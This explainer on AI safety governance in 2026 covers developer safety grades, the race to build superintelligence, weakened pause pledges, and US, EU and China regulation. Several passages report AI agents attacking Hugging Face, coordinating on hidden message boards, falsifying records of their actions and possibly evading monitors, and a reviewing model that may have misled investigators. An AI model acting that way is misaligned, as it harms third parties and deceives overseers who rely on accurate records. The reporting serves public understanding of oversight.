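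The eleven-day pause lasted about a fifth of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays in first place, so it probably set OpenAI back without putting it out of the race. No developer has yet faced a precaution that would make it lose the lead permanently. Written promises give little reassurance that developers would take such a precaution, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold.

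Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow the military unrestricted use of its model, because it objected to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. So it can keep to a limit that costs it money. But when an interviewer later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he admitted he didn't know how the military had used the system. He said the use didn't cross the company's red lines because a person had made the final decision. This is weak reassurance, because he didn't know what that person saw or how long they had to decide.

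### What the graders could see

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), last updated in July, is the most systematic comparison of developers. Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings from published documents, news reports and a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas on the American school scale, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Each company's overall score is the average of its six grades. The table leaves out the grades for current harms, governance and information sharing.

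| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
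| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of machines that match or exceed people, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its research on the problem. This category is the closest to Good's condition, and no company scored above a D+. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in late 2025, four fell and only Meta rose.

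A low grade can reflect secrecy as well as carelessness. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't verify their claims, and that it can't assess some important practices, such as how well they protect their models' weights from theft. One of the 37 headings is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and four didn't. Another is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer might reject that call in good faith. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach. Its open models do pose different problems, but a company that can't recall a model has more reason to assess the risks before releasing it.

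The high grades should be treated with as much caution. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broad range of evaluations and worked with outside testers, but running many evaluations is a different skill from running them safely. Some of the reviewers' advice was very good, though. They told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal models before using them widely inside the company, and to stop its leaders from overruling its safety advisers. They also found that xAI had no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing models, which makes the tests little more than a formality.

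METR could see much more than the index's graders. The four companies in its assessment gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined each company as a whole instead of a single model at release, which its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls a much more promising way to assess the risk of misalignment. The Hugging Face attack that summer supports this view, because the main model involved was never meant for the public and a check at release would not have covered it.

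Under the terms of this access, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and each could remove confidential details about itself. METR admits that it depends on good relations with the companies. It says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, an improvement on METR's earlier agreements.

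OpenAI set narrower terms for the investigation of the July attack. It chose the dates and excluded the quality of its safeguards, the extent of the damage and its plans for repairs. It could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and believed that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a shorter post with the same title as their report, Greenblatt (2026) calls the company's sharing of about 1,300 transcripts an excellent precedent. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found the terms extremely restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. The comparison is a good one because an airline can't exclude maintenance from a crash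 investigation.

The investigators also had more material than they could read in their six days at OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They caught it making errors, noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also falsified part of the record of what they did, though only in small and obvious experiments. Even investigators with full access may therefore struggle to establish what a large group of agents has done.

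METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The four companies that METR examined are also the top four in the index. They volunteered for the assessment, so it probably describes the more careful end of the industry. They include the makers of the strongest models of 2026, which is weak evidence against the idea that careless developers get ahead, though rich companies can more easily afford both good models and large safety teams. Far less is known about the developers with the lowest grades. DeepSeek, for example, has published no safety framework and didn't answer the survey, and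 anyone who downloads its models can run them without telling anyone what they use them for.

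## Should careful developers build it first, or should all be held back?

The developers that outsiders know least about might build superintelligence first unless somebody more careful gets there before them. Several companies have given this as a reason to compete. Their argument runs:

1. Somebody will build the machine soon, whatever we do.
2. We would take more care than the others.
3. Whoever comes first can shape what happens next.
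4. Our taking part doesn't make the race so much more dangerous that it cancels the gain.

Suppose the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if a careless developer comes first and 20 per cent if a careful one does. A careful developer with a one-in-three chance of winning then reduces the overall risk from 50 to 40 per cent by joining the race. The benefit disappears if the extra competition makes everybody hurry and adds ten percentage points to both risks. With less favourable assumptions, it takes much less to cancel the gain:

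| Assumption | Risk if the careful developer wins | Risk if a rival wins | Overall risk once it joins | Increase that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is much safer than its rivals | 20% | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| It is slightly safer | 45% | 50% | 48.3% | 1.7 points |
| Nobody can control the machine | 95% | 95% | 95% | None |

### Where the argument comes from

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early reason for haste in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he admitted that intelligent machines threaten people's existence, but thought people had "very little choice" about building them. He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus would evolve or a large asteroid would hit the Earth, and that a bigger and more competent culture would be more likely to survive.

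Natural dangers give little reason to hurry. Toby Ord estimated in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that all natural causes together have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a century. Waiting fifty years would therefore mean accepting roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction from natural causes. On this measure, the wait would be worth it if it made ultraintelligent machines even a tenth of a percentage point less likely to kill everyone.

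AI companies worry that a rival will build an ultraintelligent machine first. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December, and the email later came out in a lawsuit between them.

OpenAI's 2018 charter tried to address the danger that careful developers would start a race by trying to build AGI first. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

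OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. This was a good idea, because it would remove a competitor when the race was most dangerous. But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were safety-conscious and how close they were, and it left the details to agreements that nobody had written. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave better-than-even odds that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is close to the charter's test, though not the same, and the two companies were still competing in December.

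Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that some safety problems appear only in the most capable models, so a company that wants to study them has to build such models. Anthropic also hoped to influence laws and industry practices. It has since called its strategy a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

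### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's willingness to stop was an important part of the bet, since a careful developer that never slows down does little good by leading. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version weakened this slightly with a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

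Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

The change follows from the argument for building first, since a careful company that pauses may hand the lead to a careless rival close behind. But the median stay in first place was about seven weeks in 2026, so hardly any leader would consider its lead significant. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would pause, even if they all wanted to, because the leader's lead would be too small and the others would have no lead at all.

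Anthropic's old, unconditional pledge to pause gave employees and the public something to hold the company to. Defenders of rewriting it can fairly say that it was never worth much, since Anthropic could change it at any time. A promise to pause if named rivals also paused would have kept some of the pressure on the company without the risk of falling behind alone.

### Whether somebody will build it anyway

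When developers say that somebody else will build superintelligence, they are partly talking about each other. Only a few companies and states can afford to try, and if they all stopped, nobody would build it for some time. But each can truthfully say that the others would continue if it stopped alone, and believing this helps keep all of them going.

People have sometimes left a possible technology undeveloped. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. This precedent is encouraging but weak, because human cloning doesn't promise large profits or a military advantage.

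The argument for building first also depends on the word "soon." If somebody were bound to build the machine within fifty years, a careful developer would still have decades to work on control before having to compete. The argument needs the stronger claim that a careless developer is close behind and nothing can slow it down. Open models are about four months behind the best ones, so it is plausible that one is close behind. Whether anything can slow it down depends on what governments do.

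### Whether the careful developer is careful enough

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023, saying he wanted to build a safe AGI, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The founders may all have been sincere, but they created four more competitors. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an overall safety grade of F.

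A company's initial good intentions don't reliably predict how it will act later. Building a frontier model costs so much that its makers need investors and customers, who want new models on time. People who distrust their own ability to handle the machine are also less likely to found a company to build it, so the founders tend to be the most self-confident people.

Anthropic has a better claim than most because it ranked first in the same index, but it still got only a D+ for existential safety. The most careful developer in the industry may still not be careful enough.

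### What joining does to the race

An extra competitor shortens the leader's lead. If each developer's finishing date is equally likely to fall anywhere in a three-year period, the average gap between first and second place is 12 months with two developers, nine with three and six with five. A safety-minded company that joins can therefore reduce the time the leader might have used for safety, even if the newcomer never wins.

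Anthropic was aware of this problem. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, which set off the commercial race. Anthropic released Claude the following March, when it was no longer far ahead of public models.

Both sides can cite this episode. Anthropic's restraint didn't prevent the race, which suggests that one company's choices make little difference. But OpenAI began as a safety-minded alternative to Google, and its product did more than any other to start the race. The earliest careful developers probably changed events far more than a fifth or sixth would.

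A company at the frontier can also do good by hiring researchers who would otherwise work for someone less careful, showing that a precaution is affordable, or publishing methods that rivals adopt. It's very hard to tell whether these benefits outweigh the harm of speeding up development, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without the company. The company itself is badly placed to judge, since its existence depends on the answer.

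### What being first is worth

Suppose a careful developer builds an obedient superintelligence four months before a careless rival builds a disobedient one. The lead helps only if the careful developer can use it to stop the rival, persuade a government to do so, or build defences that the second machine can't overcome. "Shaping the outcome" can therefore mean gaining power over everybody else, and rivals may try to prevent that.

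In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions that favour a race between states to build superintelligence also imply that the race would defeat its purpose. A government would race because it expected superintelligence to give the winner a decisive military advantage. But if other governments expect the same, they will see a state that is about to win as a mortal threat and have a reason to attack it first. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control the machine. If a government does win and stays in control, the power it gains could destroy its own democracy.

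Some writers call the choice between racing to build the machine and holding back a trust dilemma. Suppose two states each value restraint by both at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between them at 1 and holding back alone at 0. Each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same, so evidence that the other is keeping its word can prevent the race. If racing alone is worth 4 instead, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

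Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more hopeful about winning in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI and then offer to share the benefits with countries that agreed to support it. A wide coalition would be less open to abuse than one government, and its opponents might give in if they couldn't catch up. But the coalition would have to hold its lead long enough for others to accept it without fighting. Amodei disagrees with Katzke and Futerman largely about control, because a government that trusts itself to control the machine will put a high value on winning alone.

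Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny that anyone can control such a machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems by training instead of designing them, so a superintelligence would end up with strange aims that nobody chose and would have little reason to keep people alive. They add that people could not learn from the first failure, because nobody would survive it. If they're right, it makes no difference whether the first developer is careful, which is the case shown in the last row of the table.

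Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares mostly attack the certainty of their conclusion. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in a short review that developers can test and retrain their models in ways that have no parallel in evolution, which the two use as a comparison. He also thought they relied too much on the assumption of a sudden jump in ability. If abilities grow gradually, people can learn from the failures of weaker machines.

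These replies are fairly strong arguments against the claim that everyone would certainly die, but they give less support to building first. Even if control is possible, a careful developer has to achieve it before its rivals build the machine, and the best evidence for control so far comes from toy problems, small models and systems that people can still check. A developer that puts the chance of disaster from its own machine at 20 per cent has a good reason to want to build it before a careless rival does, but a better reason to want nobody to build one until that chance is much lower.

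### The case for holding everyone back

People proposed giving up dangerous machines long before they could build any. In an 1863 article, Samuel Butler, who later wrote *Erewhon*, recommended that people destroy all machines, according to lukeprog.

Good's plan would have changed who controlled superintelligence without delaying it. In 1962 he proposed a single machine under the United Nations because he feared that several might come into conflict, but he wanted it only "sooner or later". He called a union of the American and Russian machines "a possible route to world government". D. F. Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, which lukeprog also describes, starts from a similar race between the superpowers, but in it a machine takes control of the planet.

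The association Good proposed in 1970 was more modest and practical. He argued that even if the machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the consequences would be so enormous that it wasn't too early to discuss safeguards. This is a good argument for preparing, which doesn't require anyone to stop work. Two years later, the researchers at Villa Serbelloni decided to wait.

The best-known modern call to stop is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, were among the first to sign. The statement puts the burden of proof on the builders, who could go ahead if they met both conditions.

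By 2026 more people in the industry were talking about slowing down. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). The other two steps need rivals to agree. Amodei had moved some way from the strategy of winning first, but Anthropic continued to compete.

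Others wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December. In a September poll that AP helped to conduct, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. They might not support a halt, though, particularly once they knew its drawbacks.

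A ban on superintelligence also has to stop developers well before they reach it. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a machine too capable to control, so a law would have to limit something measurable, such as computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest an extremely strict limit, with international monitoring of anyone who has more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

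### Lost benefits, cheating and power

About 60 million people die every year. If superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. But about eight billion people are alive, so the delay would still save more lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations, which this calculation ignores, would strengthen the case for delay. However, a pause during which nobody learned how to control the machine would only postpone the danger along with the benefits.

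Much of the benefit might not require superintelligence. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields long before it did so generally. A law that allowed a specialised system to search for new drugs would preserve more of the benefit than one that stopped all frontier work. But it would be harder to enforce, because specialised and general systems use the same chips and many of the same methods.

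Cheating is a more serious problem. The biggest data centres are hard to hide because they need hundreds of megawatts of power, but inspectors can't see a better algorithm from outside. A limit set in computing operations would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

Even hardware is hard to track, as the chip trade shows. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, on suspicion of smuggling. The Commerce Department did not act until November on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would probably have better access than these officials did, because the parties would have agreed to inspections, but they would also have to find chips that somebody had already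 hidden.

Anyone with enough power to stop every careless developer could abuse that power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favoured. A world authority would be even more dangerous if it kept the only superintelligence for itself, as Good's United Nations would have done. Careful developers who built it first could also abuse their enormous power, and fewer people would have agreed to give it to them. An agency that could inspect data centres and shut them down, but not train its own models, seems safer than either.

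A pause may do harm if careless developers refuse to join it. Suppose the three most careful companies stop for a year, and a fourth that is six months behind carries on. The fourth will be about six months ahead when the others resume, unless it had been relying on their discoveries. This is the best argument against a voluntary pause by a few companies, but it doesn't apply to rules that bind the fourth company too. In September, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), so a voluntary agreement would not have included him.

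### Reporting and resident inspectors

A government can't slow an intelligence explosion it doesn't know about. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark of Anthropic and Pachocki of OpenAI, recommend that developers report standard measurements to governments and independent auditors. These would include the share of research contributions made by AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how spending is divided among staff, experiments and running AIs that do research. Outsiders could use the spending figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort, much more accurately than they can now.

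Reporting would help most with a developer who is careless through ignorance, because filling in the form would make its managers look at a danger they might never have considered. A reckless developer already knows about the danger and could understate the figures, so somebody has to check them.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluators to work inside some companies, or to test new systems before the companies use them internally. They compare this with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps resident inspectors. An evaluator in the building might have noticed the message boards that OpenAI's agents were using weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But noticing them would have been enough only if the company had then acted. To restrain a reckless developer, the evaluator would need the power to stop work or to call someone who had it.

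The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September don't yet solve this problem. The arrangement is voluntary, so it covers developers that were already among the more careful, and they can later withdraw.

Chan and colleagues also propose limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. They say governments would have to prepare these measures in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal lawmaking. A careless developer would gain much less by hurrying if the law limited how fast it could advance.

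### Audits, fines and lawsuits

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in December 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in that much in less than 20 minutes, so the law works mainly by making carelessness public. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks.

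The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July. It covers developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on them in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its authors, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also add audit and disclosure duties for recursive self-improvement, Lau and colleagues report. Those duties would come closest to Good's concern, because they would apply to machines that help build their successors.

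The threshold of 10^26 operations spares small companies, but it will let more dangerous models through as algorithms improve. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, in three years a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and the law wouldn't apply. Congress could avoid this by letting a regulator lower the threshold or by also using tests of ability.

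Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. AP lists federal standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reporting among the leading ideas for a law, and some lawmakers also want companies to keep a "kill switch" for their systems. But there was no consensus on what a final law should contain. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

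His administration has opposed much milder rules. In February the White House called a Utah Republican's bill "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

Liability laws would let the victims of an accident sue more easily. A company can't fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, but courts could make it pay more for near misses. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed this, together with compulsory insurance, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For example, if one in a thousand break-ins of a certain kind would cause $1 trillion of damage, a court could add $1 billion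 to the bill for each harmless one. Even a developer who thought the danger imaginary would pay for it through insurance premiums. But courts and insurers would need a believable estimate of that one-in-a-thousand chance.

### The White House accord

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the accord isn't specifically about machines that surpass people. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating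 them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was also considering whether to make the accord binding.

The accord was still voluntary in December, but it now had some deadlines. Administration officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the end of January.

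These steps could help a negligent company, because an auditor may notice precautions that its managers forgot. The accord also covers xAI, the lowest-graded American company in the Future of Life Institute's index. But a reckless company could choose a lenient auditor or ignore a strict one without breaking any law. Developers that haven't signed, including DeepSeek and Mistral, can carry on as before.

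### Treaties and sabotage

Rules in one country don't bind a careless developer in another, but a verified agreement between countries could, if inspectors counted the chips in large data centres and checked what they were doing. This would affect a careless developer more than any other measure, because there would be a good chance of somebody noticing and stopping a forbidden training run. It would also reassure careful developers that they could slow down without a cheat overtaking them. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare the verification tools now, before there is an agreement.

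Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) describe a harsher method in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's attempt to dominate the world through AI, with anything from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and want states to make it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and keeping data centres away from cities.

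One advantage of deterrence is that it doesn't require a careless developer's consent. A government that expected an attack might also restrain its own companies. But the threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has become dangerous. A breakthrough in algorithms could look like ordinary research, which would make it harder to recognise than a missile launch. Rivals who attacked too late would achieve nothing, and those who attacked because of a false alarm might start a war. Sabotage would also stop a careful project as readily as a careless one. Deterrence seems best as a last resort behind an agreement, with inspections to reduce false alarms.

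### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the talks would take place by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' published descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

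In November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China had begun a dialogue on AI. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

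When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But in a speech at the same summit, he rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to the Brazilian outlet Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The two statements are compatible if he wants each country to write its own rules, but then nobody would check the other side's rules.

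In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed on one principle, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He adds that this won't affect the competition between the two countries, and that American companies need to keep their lead. The principle concerns how armies use AI and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops it. An official who approves whatever the machine recommends could also satisfy it.

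Even the warning channel depends on laws that don't yet exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely example would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Even with such laws, the channel would not have helped in the first days after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible.

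Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. He said China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up.
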